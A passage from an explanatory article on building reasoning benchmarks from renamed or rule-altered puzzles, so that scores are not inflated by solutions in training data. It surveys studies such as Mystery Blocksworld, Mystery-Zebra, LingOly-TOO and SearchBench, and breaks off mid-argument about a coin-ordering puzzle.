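# Designing Reasoning Benchmarks with Modified Puzzles to Avoid Solutions Already in Training Data

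## Why solved puzzles in training data distort reasoning scores

Researchers compare large language models on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Puzzles are common in reasoning benchmarks because the question includes the rules and solving it takes little outside knowledge. But people usually publish puzzles with their solutions, and developers train models on much of what people publish. A model that gets a well-known puzzle right may have worked it out or reproduced a solution from its training data, and the score counts both as a success.

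The problem is usually called contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test items or material close enough to them to raise the score.

### How a model comes across puzzles

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of mostly internet text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the open model of the same name, whose training data anyone can inspect. Text on that scale very probably includes puzzle pages. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) draws on 97 well-known logic puzzles, many of which appear on several websites, including Wikipedia. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes 23,777 more from a single forum, Puzzling Stack Exchange, where the person who posts a puzzle normally knows the answer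 already and marks the reply that finds it, so the question and confirmed solution appear on the same page.

Post-training comes later and uses chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes successful ones more likely. Developers deliberately include puzzles at this stage. The recipe in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) includes about 12,000 generated puzzle tasks of 29 types, including Sudoku, or roughly 400 per type on average. Its puzzle collection is derived from *SynLogic* (2025), a set of 35 generated logic tasks built for training. Olmo 3 was trained on program-generated problems and worked solutions to puzzles even before post-training, in a stage that Ettinger and colleagues call midtraining. A current model's training data may therefore include Sudoku both in ordinary web text and in exercises generated for training.

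### Why a correct answer to a famous riddle is weak evidence

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. A person who hears this for the first time has to drop the obvious reading of "Friday", while a model trained on many copies of the riddle only has to continue a familiar text.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate recall from reasoning. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy now leaves on Monday, and counting the days explains it. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 human adults averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The more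 closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail on the altered version.

That last result is hard to explain without memory. The models may still do more than look answers up, since they got half of the altered riddles right, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to the literal reading most of the time. The researchers also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, which probably matters a good deal. In an earlier test, *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved about 60% of 149 altered classic puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of intermediate steps, solved 30%. Both models are old by now. Still, a score of 85% on the original riddles is weak evidence of what a model will do when the familiar answer no longer fits.

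### Stored answers, methods and formats

A puzzle can overlap with training data in several ways, and a benchmark designer needs to know which kind of overlap a given alteration removes. A puzzle type is a set of puzzles with the same rules, such as Sudoku. An instance is one puzzle of that type, with its own numbers, grid or clues.

A model may have stored the answer to a particular puzzle. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation in this narrow sense as the capacity to reproduce a training text almost token for token, which usually survives only small changes of wording. Tests for it typically check whether a model solves a puzzle but fails on a slightly changed version that needs the same principles. Memorisation does not rule out other learning. In the experiments of *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), two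 small models memorised many of the logic puzzles they trained on, and their reasoning on such puzzles improved as they memorised more.

A model may also have stored the method for a puzzle type. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in two models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had changed the probability of the models' answers. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For simple mathematics problems, it almost never did. Documents showing how to do that sort of calculation appeared instead, and the same document tended to help with many problems of the same kind.

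Researchers disagree about whether such a method counts as reasoning. Ruis and colleagues describe it as a generalisable strategy, unlike retrieval. Nwadike and colleagues are stricter, and compare two imagined models, one that has seen 3 school mathematics questions and another that has seen 10,000. The first may need to search for a solution to its next question, while for the second the task can be closer to muscle memory. Both descriptions seem fair. A practised method does solve new instances, but a score that rests on it predicts little about performance on unpractised puzzle types.

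The last possibility is that the model has stored a benchmark's format, meaning how its questions look, what kind of answer they require and which structures recur. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on that half, and by as much on the held-out half, but stayed at 28% on a different set of detective stories. They call such a gain shallow generalisation because it extends only to unseen items of the same benchmark. The comparison is weakened by the low score on the detective stories, where guessing alone would earn about 24% and a model that close to chance has little room to show a small gain.

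A difference in format can also keep a model from using an answer it has stored. Ettinger and colleagues found that all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into their midtraining data, and the model did slightly better after they removed it. They cite an explanation from the developers of another open model, who suggest that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. A leak is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it does not prove that the score is too high.

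### What a fresh Sudoku removes

A standard Sudoku is a partly filled grid of 81 cells, which the solver must complete so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In one experiment, *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trains a model on 400,000 solved Sudokus and tests it on 2,000 held-out ones. The model reads each puzzle as a string of 81 symbols, with stars for the blanks, and writes out 81 digits.

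The model has never trained on the held-out grids, so it can't recall their solutions. It can still use methods learned from other Sudokus, such as inferring that if a row already holds 5, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 1, the blank must be 2. The format, including the stars, is also familiar from training. This is fine for the purpose of that experiment, but a high score would show that the model can solve Sudokus of this sort in this notation and shouldn't be read as a measure of reasoning in general.

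A model can train on a puzzle equivalent to a test puzzle without having trained on the test puzzle itself. Swapping all the 1s and 7s in an old Sudoku produces a different string of symbols, but the old solution, with the same swap, solves it. There are 362,880 ways to relabel the nine digits. Spiesberger and colleagues define an exact duplicate as a training item that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting, and a semantic duplicate as one that is worded differently, but where learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The relabelled Sudoku is a semantic duplicate, and a filter that looks for shared runs of text will tend to miss it. Which puzzles count as semantic duplicates is a matter of judgement, because someone who has fully learned one Sudoku has arguably learned them all. When the same researchers searched for duplicates of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of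 logic-grid puzzles, they did not count the many much easier puzzles of the same type.

### Why combinatorial puzzles make convenient tests

Riddles are hard to grade. Of the answers Sharma and colleagues accepted for their forum puzzles, only 45–60% could be matched directly to the reference answer, and another language model had to judge the rest. They also estimate that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer.

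Combinatorial puzzles avoid most of this. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (Borazjanizadeh, Herzig et al., 2024) defines a combinatorial problem as finding an optimal object in a finite set, such as the shortest route through a maze or the cheapest selection of coins that reaches a total. For such puzzles, a designer can write three programs. A generator produces new instances of a puzzle type. A solver is a conventional program that finds a correct solution or shows that none exists. A verifier checks whether a proposed solution obeys the rules and reaches the goal. For Sudoku, it only has to check the 27 rows, columns and boxes and compare the solution with the given digits. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, verification amounts to comparing the answer with a stored key.

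Puzzle instances are also plentiful. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer more than 100 generators with matching verifiers in *REASONING GYM*. Each generator has difficulty settings, so a designer can enlarge the grid or lengthen the list of numbers when models improve. They built the library for training as well as testing, which is convenient but means that a model may have trained on the same kinds of puzzles used to test it. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) uses logic puzzles partly because their solutions can be long, taking dozens to hundreds of deductive moves.

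Many combinatorial puzzles are NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check fast. Here "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and the known methods that always succeed can take far too long on large instances. NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with size, so a small instance may still be easy. An answer is quick to check if the puzzle requires only a legal route, but if it requires the shortest route, checking that no shorter one exists generally takes a solver.

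### What "new" can mean

Researchers who alter puzzles commonly claim that a model is unlikely to have seen the altered versions solved in its training data. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues make this claim for SearchBench, a set of search puzzles with modified rules. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* makes a related claim for unaltered puzzles, because the Japanese community site they come from rarely publishes solutions. Both claims are plausible, but they rely on assumptions about what is likely to be online, and few developers let outsiders search their training data to check. Before testing such a claim, it helps to specify what is supposed to be new.

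A puzzle generator does not guarantee even the weakest claim, that a particular puzzle is new. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in one generated puzzle collection, 84.8% of the crossword clues in the evaluation data appeared in the training data with the same answers. Sharma and colleagues used dates as another kind of evidence, comparing scores on puzzles from 2020 or earlier with scores on 56 puzzles that people posted after 1 May 2026. All nine models scored lower on the newer puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fell from 76.7% to 66.7%. With so few new puzzles, though, a ten-point gap is barely larger than chance variation, and the new puzzles may be harder. A recently posted puzzle may also be a rehash of an old one.

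*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on invented language rules. To support the claim that the rules were new, it searched several popular text collections for pieces of them and favoured letter pairs that are rare in English. This is better evidence than most benchmarks offer, but it can go out of date. Weeks after a pilot study, ChatGPT seemed to the authors to recall fragments of at least one rule.

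The strongest claim is that a puzzle requires new reasoning, and showing that its instances and rules are absent from the training data does not establish this. Suppose a designer adds to Sudoku the rule that neighbouring cells may not sum to ten, generates a thousand instances, and shows that neither the grids nor the rule occur in the training data. A model can still cross out impossible digits until one remains, as in ordinary Sudoku, with one more reason for crossing out. To show that the reasoning is new, the designer would have to argue that no familiar method works with a small adjustment, which depends on the structure of the puzzle and on everything the model was trained on. Much of the dispute over altered puzzles comes from treating evidence of a new instance as evidence of new reasoning.

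The designer first decides which kind of newness the benchmark needs to support its claim, then whether to change the known puzzle's wording, rules or answer. The next steps are to write the generator, solver and verifier, check the instances for errors and duplicates, and test whether memorization still affects the scores. The designer must also decide how much to publish, since every released puzzle could become training data for the next model.

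## Changing the wording and symbols but keeping the logic

Obfuscation, the mildest way to alter a puzzle, replaces its words or symbols but keeps its logical structure, as in the Sudoku with its 1s and 7s swapped. The designer can reuse the old solution with the same replacements, and the puzzle is just as hard for a conventional solver. But a model that has only memorized the text of a famous answer, such as "the Norwegian drinks water", can no longer score by repeating it.

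### How to rename a puzzle

Suppose a Norwegian, a Dane and a Swede live in a row of three houses, and each drinks something different: coffee, tea or milk. The left column below gives three clues and the solution, and the right column gives the same puzzle with new names.

| Original | Renamed |
|---|---|
| The Norwegian lives in the first house. | The baker lives in the first house. |
| The Dane drinks tea. | The pilot plays the violin. |
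| The milk drinker lives immediately to the right of the tea drinker. | The flute player lives immediately to the right of the violin player. |
| Solution: Norwegian, coffee; Dane, tea; Swede, milk | Solution: baker, piano; pilot, violin; nurse, flute |

The reasoning is the same in both columns. The Norwegian has the first house, so the Dane, who drinks tea, has the second or third. Someone lives to the right of the tea drinker, so the tea is in the second house and the milk in the third, which leaves coffee for the Norwegian.

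To make the right column, the designer first lists every name that carries meaning, here three nationalities and three drinks. The designer leaves out words such as "first" and "immediately to the right" because they express the puzzle's logic. The designer then replaces each listed name with its own new name everywhere, including in the question and the answer format.

The designer then checks that no clue depended on an old meaning. If a clue had put "the person with the cold drink" in the third house, it would make no sense after instruments replaced drinks, and the designer would have to rewrite it to name the milk drinker. New names can also introduce unintended hints. "Pianist" would be a bad replacement for "Swede", because a solver might assume that the pianist plays the piano, which is false in this puzzle.

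Finally, the designer applies the same renaming to the old solution. Alternatively, a program can translate the model's answer back into the old names and pass it to the original verifier.

### Mystery Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a standard exercise in AI planning, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, then the same problems in a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld.

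In the disguised version, picking up a block from the table becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", stacking it on another block becomes "overcome" and unstacking it becomes "feast". The facts are also renamed, so "harmony" means that the hand is empty and "object a craves object b" means that block a is on block b. In one problem, b craves c and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. In the original wording, the hand takes b off c, puts it on the table, picks up c and stacks it on b.

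The prompt lists which facts each action requires and which it changes, which is all a solver needs. Even so, in a zero-shot test, where the prompt contained no worked example, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems (376) but only 0.8% of the disguised ones (5). It was the best conventional language model on the ordinary problems. With one example, no conventional model scored above 4.3% on the disguised problems.

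OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The odd words might have entered its training data by then, so Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version with random 16-character strings, of which o1-preview solved 37.3%. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) reported that the smaller o1-mini solved 56.6% of problems with the ordinary names, 19.1% with the odd words and 3.5% with random strings. They also tested o1-preview on Logistics, a planning domain about delivering packages, where its score fell from 94% to 52% when random strings replaced the names.

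### Does strange wording make a puzzle harder?

These drops show that the models depended on the names, but not why. Words like "block" and "stack" may have helped the models recall solutions or methods from their training data, which they could no longer do with the new names. The disguised text may also be harder to read. Mystery Blocksworld is barely grammatical (a block with nothing on top of it becomes "province object"), and words such as "attack" suggest meanings unrelated to the puzzle.

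Random strings avoid misleading meanings but create a problem with tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while a random 16-character string takes several. The model has to copy each string exactly and tell nine of them apart, four for actions and five for facts. People would find this hard too, so a model's mistakes alone don't show that it has memorised Blocksworld.

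Valmeekam and colleagues tested this objection by adding a translation key to the prompt, which explained, for instance, that "harmony" means the hand is empty. GPT-4 then solved 10% of the disguised problems, compared with one in 600 without the key and about 34% of the ordinary problems. The researchers argue that language models translate well, so a model that could really plan should have closed most of the gap. This is some evidence against the reading explanation, but GPT-4 still had to translate the problem, plan and translate the plan back, and a mistake at any step would make the answer wrong. Testing translation alone would have helped by showing how often GPT-4 made mistakes in it.

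In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems from their own generator and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. The open model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% of the problems with no names replaced, then 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% as the share of replaced names increased. It always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and from actions that the rules did not allow at that point.

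Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. Every version has the same shortest plan, so a change in the underlying problem can't explain the drop. But the experiment can't distinguish trouble interpreting the new names from reliance on memory, because both would cause more failures as more names change. An illegal move, for example, could occur because the model misread a rule or because it could no longer apply a routine learned in training.

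The o1 results suggest that random strings lower accuracy more than odd words do, but this comparison is also confounded, because the random-string version used a different prompt format and the odd words had been public for longer. Odd words may also trigger safety filters. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no answers on Mystery Blocksworld because its filter blocked the output as possibly dangerous, perhaps in response to words such as "attack" and "pain".

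### Newer models on renamed planning problems

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains and replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string. Their tasks are also much larger, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved. It includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model that Corrêa et al. added in an update.

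| Model | Original names | Random strings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 tasks with either set of names, so Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched it even on the random strings. But the model wrote considerably more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. A designer who records only right and wrong answers would miss this effect of the renaming.

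The reasoning text also showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid) and two other disguised domains from their structure alone, but never recognised the remaining four. The disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If the model had succeeded mainly by identifying old puzzles, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise. The result counts against that explanation, although the comparison is rough because each group has only four domains.

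A designer can also replace the whole setting of a puzzle. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, 2026) tested models on Blocksworld and on a formally equivalent task about paths in a graph, to separate reasoning about structure from word associations. They found that reasoning models significantly outperformed LAMA, a widely used conventional planner, on complex problems with several goals.

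### Mystery-Zebra: ordinary words in place of the old ones

A designer can avoid much of the reading problem by choosing new names that fit naturally into the puzzle. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, did this for the "Einstein" and "Zebra" puzzles, two famous grid puzzles whose solutions are on many websites. Each has five houses in a row and five categories, such as pets and drinks. Their benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, contains 4,290 puzzles: the two originals, 19 altered versions of each, and 4,250 new puzzles from a generator.

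They translated the clues into symbols, such as A = B, and then rewrote them as uniform sentences. One version keeps all the old names and changes only the sentences, so that "The Brit lives in a Red house" becomes "The british is the person who likes red". Other versions also replace one to five of the categories, for example drinks with hobbies. Another kind keeps the categories but changes every item in them, so a yellow house might become azure.

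The score is the share of grid cells that a model fills correctly, and random guessing scores 20%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were almost perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but their scores fell to close to 20% when all the names were new, even if the categories stayed the same.

The version with the old names serves as a control because it has the same clumsy sentences as the fully renamed puzzles. On the Zebra puzzle, most models did better on this version than on the original, and GPT-4o mini reached 97%. So the clumsy sentences do not explain the drop. Tokenisation probably doesn't either, since the new names are mostly everyday words.

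DeepSeek-R1's mistakes also suggest that it relied on memory. In a sample of its wrong answers to partly renamed puzzles, it filled in every row with original names correctly and made errors only in the rows with new names. The rows of a grid puzzle depend on one another, so a model that worked out the whole puzzle would be unlikely to get only the rows with original names right.

Beyer and Reed also compared the renamed puzzles with generated ones of the same size. The open-weight models scored about the same on both, which we would expect if renaming only removed the advantage of a famous puzzle. But the study disguises only two puzzles, and many of the models solved almost none of the new five-by-five grids. Scores that close to guessing can't fall much further, so it would be hard to detect whether renaming itself makes a puzzle harder.

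Generators can build in this variety from the start. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) generates zebra puzzles in several languages and themes, with 14 types of clue and optional red herrings (clues that give no useful information).

### LingOly-TOO: replacing a writing system

Linguistics Olympiads are competitions in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. A model may already know the language and skip the reasoning. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the spelling in 82 problems from the UK competition, with up to six new spellings per problem. The resulting benchmark has 1,203 questions with 6,995 parts.

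Swapping letters at random could make a problem unsolvable. In one Turkish problem, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The solver has to notice that the vowels come in pairs. Exchanging the pair e, i with the pair o, u preserves this pattern. If e and i were replaced with vowels from different pairs, the suffix would no longer follow the previous vowel in a natural way, and the solver might not be able to work out the rule. The researchers wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for each problem by hand. They also removed the names of the languages, but left people's names and helpful loanwords unchanged.

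The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the highest score on the respelled ones was 48%, from GPT-5, released in August 2025. Because every problem has several spellings, Khouja and colleagues also calculated scores using only the version of each question that a model did worst on. GPT-5 scored 29% on this measure.

They ran more controls than the other studies, and the results point in different directions:

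- They removed the examples from the prompt, so that reasoning could not produce the answers. GPT-4o still scored 8% on the original spelling and 2% on the new ones, and in some cases it simply translated a sentence into correct Welsh. This is good evidence that the old spelling gave access to stored knowledge, because a model that has nothing to work from gains little by reading more easily.
- They tested a few models on five problems that nobody had yet published online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 25% to 15% and GPT-4o from 16% to 9%. Memorised answers can't explain this, although knowledge of the languages or difficulty with the new spelling could.
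- They gave six easy problems to 172 people, half of whom saw a new spelling. The participants spoke only English, so they had no knowledge of the languages to lose, yet their average score fell from 21.7% to 16.0%.
- They split the text into single characters, or put dashes between the characters, to see whether better tokenisation would help the open model Aya-23-35B. It did not raise the score on the respelled problems.

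The trial with people supports the objection to some extent, because it suggests that strange spelling makes problems harder even when solvers have no memorised answers to lose. On the same six problems, the models' average drop (given as 8.6 points in one place in the paper and 12.8 in another) was larger than the human drop, but the drop for reasoning models was about the same as the human one. The added difficulty could therefore explain the reasoning models' whole loss on these easy problems.

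The tokenisation test is weaker than it looks. Aya scored only 8.7% on the original problems and 5.0% on the respelled ones. Putting a dash between characters lowered these scores to 5.1% and 4.5%, nearly closing the gap, mainly because the original problems became harder. This result is hard to interpret because splitting up a familiar word may both make it harder to read and remove the knowledge attached to it.

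Drops also tended to be larger for widely spoken languages, at least on the harder problems. This fits the explanation that models were using their knowledge of those languages. But tokenisers also work best on languages that are common in training data, so new spelling would disrupt tokenisation more in Italian than in a language with few speakers.

### FCoReBench: rewriting the rules in new words

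A designer may also keep a puzzle's contents and disguise only its description. Mittal, Kartik and colleagues (2024) collected 31 puzzle types from Wikipedia and puzzle publishers for *PuzzleBench*, which they later renamed FCoReBench. They rewrote the rules in their own words and hid the puzzles' names so that a model could not easily use what it had learned about them in training.

They also stated the rules for puzzles of any size. Their Sudoku has n rows and n columns, where n is a perfect square, so one description covers 4×4, 9×9 and 16×16 grids. The test instances are typically larger than the solved examples, and a verification script accepts any valid solution. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30.5% of the instances when it answered directly after seeing two examples, compared with about 18% for random guessing.

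Larger grids make it less likely that a model has stored the solution to a given puzzle. Rewriting the rules probably achieves less, because the new description of Sudoku still gives the usual rules for rows, columns and boxes, and anyone who knows the game will recognise it. Mittal and colleagues did not report how models do with the original names and descriptions, so we can't tell from their results whether hiding them made any difference.

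### When renaming is enough

The objection that renamed puzzles may be harder to read matters only when scores drop. If a model scores as well on the renamed puzzles as on the originals, it did not need the old names, and any extra reading difficulty makes the result stronger. Obfuscation is therefore a good test of a modest claim, such as that a model's score on a published puzzle collection does not depend on recognising the published text. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to passing such a test in planning.

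If the score drops, the designer needs controls before attributing the drop to memorization. Of the controls above, the most useful for a new benchmark are probably a version with the old names in the new sentence patterns, as in Mystery-Zebra, and a trial with people who have never seen the puzzle. Ordinary words in natural sentences are a better default than random strings, which are mainly useful for testing whether a model can work without help from meaning. It also helps to use several renamings per puzzle, because one unlucky choice of words can distort the result. A later section covers the paired statistics needed to test whether the remaining difference is larger than chance.

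Even if a renamed puzzle can't be recognised, the method that solves the original still works, so a designer who wants a practised method to fail has to change the rules. Like the relabelled Sudoku, a renamed puzzle is a semantic duplicate of the original, and someone who has practised grid puzzles will cross out the same cells whether the clues are about tea or violins. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, which works just as well when the blocks have random names.

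## Changing the rules, the goal or the cost

Changing a known puzzle's moves, constraints, goal or costs usually makes a memorized solution fail. The familiar solving method sometimes fails too, as designers often expect, but it still works under other rule changes, and a few changes make the puzzle much smaller than the original. It is hard to tell what effect a change has had without working through the altered puzzle.

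### What a designer can alter

In the ordinary 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles and a blank fill a three-by-three tray, and the solver slides tiles into the blank until the numbers are in order. A designer can change:

- the permitted moves, for example by letting the blank swap places only with diagonal neighbours
- the constraints, for example by forbidding tiles 1 and 2 ever to touch
- the goal, for example by asking for all the even numbers in the top rows
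- the cost, for example by charging for each move the number on the tile, so that the shortest solution may not be the cheapest
- the board, for example by making it oblong or removing a corner.

SearchBench, a set of search puzzles by Borazjanizadeh and colleagues, uses all of these changes. It has 1,107 instances of 11 problem types in five categories, and most types combine several of them.

| Category | Problem type | Altered task |
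|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzles | Number tiles | Slide tiles with arbitrary numbers into descending order in the fewest moves. |
| | Letter tiles | Spell a list of words in the fewest swaps. The blank swaps only with diagonal neighbours and must end in the top left corner. |
| Subset sums | Taxed coins | Reach a total with the least tax, obeying a rule about the order of odd and even coins. |
| | Water jugs | Bring a row of buckets to given levels in the fewest steps, using only full jugs. No bucket may ever hold more than the next one. |
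| Sorting | Restricted sorting | Sort coloured blocks at the lowest price. A block may go only to an empty stack or a stack of its own colour, and each stack has its own price. |
| | Colour sorting | Sort balls by colour in the fewest moves, in tubes of limited size. |
| Under-determined grids | Magic square | Fill a grid with different numbers so that one row, one column and one diagonal reach separate totals, keeping the overall sum as low as possible. |
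| | Consecutive grid | Make every row and column rise or fall steadily, keeping the sum of certain lines as low as possible. |
| Pathfinding | Traffic | Cross a city in the least time, stopping at least once in each of three districts. |
| | Trampolines | Reach a target in the fewest jumps, with an exact number of diagonal jumps. |
| | City graph | Visit two given cities twice each, and no other city more than once, by the shortest route. |

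### SearchBench scores in text and in code

In 2024, GPT-4 solved 1.4% of SearchBench by reasoning step by step in text, and o1-preview solved 18.6%. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the fact that the problems require trying several paths and backtracking, which is difficult for a model that generates text one token at a time.

They then asked GPT-4 to write a program instead, one that used A* search, a standard algorithm from 1968. A* keeps a list of partial solutions and always extends the one with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete solution that A* takes from the list has the lowest possible cost.

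In the most successful set-up, GPT-4 wrote a program for a problem type and the researchers ran it on one instance. If the program crashed, ran out of time, found nothing or returned an answer in the wrong format, GPT-4 tried again. Once a program passed, GPT-4 only had to write a short function containing the data for each further instance. The magic squares took one attempt and the consecutive grids took 13. GPT-4 produced correct solutions for over 57% of the benchmark with this set-up.

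Both models are long out of date, but the gap between 1.4% and 57% is still useful because the model and the rules were the same in both tests. Most of the difficulty of solving the puzzles in text must have come from carrying out a long search without mistakes. A low score on SearchBench is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on memorised solutions. Stronger evidence would require the model's scores on the ordinary versions of the same puzzles, at the same size.

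One finding does suggest that GPT-4 relied on familiar versions of the puzzles. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4's A* programs that had returned suboptimal solutions. Only 20% of the programs for sliding puzzles encoded the goal correctly, compared with 74% for pathfinding problems. The researchers suggest that the sliding puzzles' unusual goals caused the errors, since GPT-4 would have learned the conventional one. But the percentages cover only failed programs, and a board of letters may simply be harder to write out correctly than a destination.

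When the researchers also added a solved example from the same category to the prompt, GPT-4 solved at most 15 more of the roughly 100 instances of any type. They conclude that problems within a category differ considerably. Another explanation is that examples from other categories had already shown GPT-4 how to structure an A* program, so one more example added little. A* can solve all 11 types, which suggests that the new rules did not require a new algorithm.

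### A new goal that only renames the tiles

The number-tile puzzle is less altered than it looks. In one instance, the goal is to rearrange the board on the left into descending order, with the blank in the bottom right corner. Replacing the largest number, 97, with 1, the next largest, 55, with 2, and so on down to 9, which becomes 8, gives the board on the right.

| SearchBench instance | After renaming |
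|---|---|
| 12, 55, blank | 7, 2, blank |
| 35, 97, 43 | 4, 1, 3 |
| 17, 25, 9 | 6, 5, 8 |

The goal is now 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 7, 8, blank at the bottom, the same goal as in the ordinary 8-puzzle. Any sequence of moves that solves one board also solves the other. The apparent change of goal is therefore obfuscation, and the instance is a semantic duplicate of an 8-puzzle that may well be in the training data. The oblong boards in the harder instances are a more substantial change, although the usual search methods work on them too.

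### A new move that shrinks the puzzle

The letter-tile puzzle has a new move. In one instance, the solver must spell "cam", "hill", "pray" and "doer", with the blank in the top left corner.

| Start | Goal |
|---|---|
| i c a m | □ c a m |
| h p l o | h i l l |
| □ r a y | p r a y |
| d l e r | d o e r |

If the board is coloured like a chessboard, a diagonal step never changes the blank's colour, so the blank stays on the eight squares that share the colour of the top left corner. The letters on the other eight squares (c, m, h, l, r, y, d and e) can never move, so the puzzle can be solved only if they are already in the right place, which they are.

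The blank and seven letters share the remaining eight squares, so the solver can reach at most 8! = 40,320 arrangements. The ordinary four-by-four puzzle with 15 distinct tiles has 16!/2, or about 10 trillion, reachable arrangements.

The true number is smaller still. The top left and bottom right corners each have only one diagonal neighbour. If the blank enters one of these corners, it has to leave the way it came, which puts the letter back. That leaves six squares where letters can change places for good, and their diagonal connections form the same pattern as an ordinary board of two rows and three columns:

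| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | row 1, column 3 | row 2, column 2 | row 3, column 1 |
| Lower row | row 2, column 4 | row 3, column 3 | row 4, column 2 |

Cells that are adjacent in this small table are diagonal neighbours on the original board. The table starts as "a p □" over "o a l", and the solver must turn it into "a □ p" over "l a o". The blank then makes one last diagonal move into the corner, which brings the i down to complete "hill".

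A two-by-three sliding puzzle has 6!/2 = 360 reachable arrangements. Another 120 have the blank in one of the two corners, for a total of 480, about 20 billion times fewer than in the ordinary puzzle. A program can list them instantly. Larger boards have more arrangements to search, but the diagonal rule still fixes the tiles on half the squares. A SearchBench board of five rows and six columns has at most 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, reachable arrangements.

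The instance can still be hard for a model working in text, which may never notice the frozen letters and may lose track of the board after a few swaps. But the more unusual move does not make this puzzle harder. The key observation also comes from an old trick in recreational mathematics, colouring a board like a chessboard.

### A new constraint that almost disappears

In the taxed coin problem, each coin has a value and a tax, and the solver has to reach a given total while paying the least tax. Without further rules, this is a version of the subset-sum problem. The textbook method goes through the coins one by one and keeps a table of the lowest tax found so far for every total up to the target.

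SearchBench adds a rule about the order of the coins. A coin smaller than the previous one must be even, and a coin equal to or larger than the previous one must be odd. The problem statement doesn't restrict the first coin. The solver now seems to need the right order as well as the right coins, and ten coins have 3,628,800 possible orders.

The order hardly matters. If no two of the chosen even coins have the same value, a valid order exists unless the smallest coin is odd and the largest is even.

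That case fails because two different coins would both have to come first. An odd smallest coin can only come after a coin that is no larger, which must be another copy of the same value, so one of these copies has to come first. An even largest coin can only come after a larger coin, and there is none, so it has to come first as well.

In every other case, a valid order is easy to write down:

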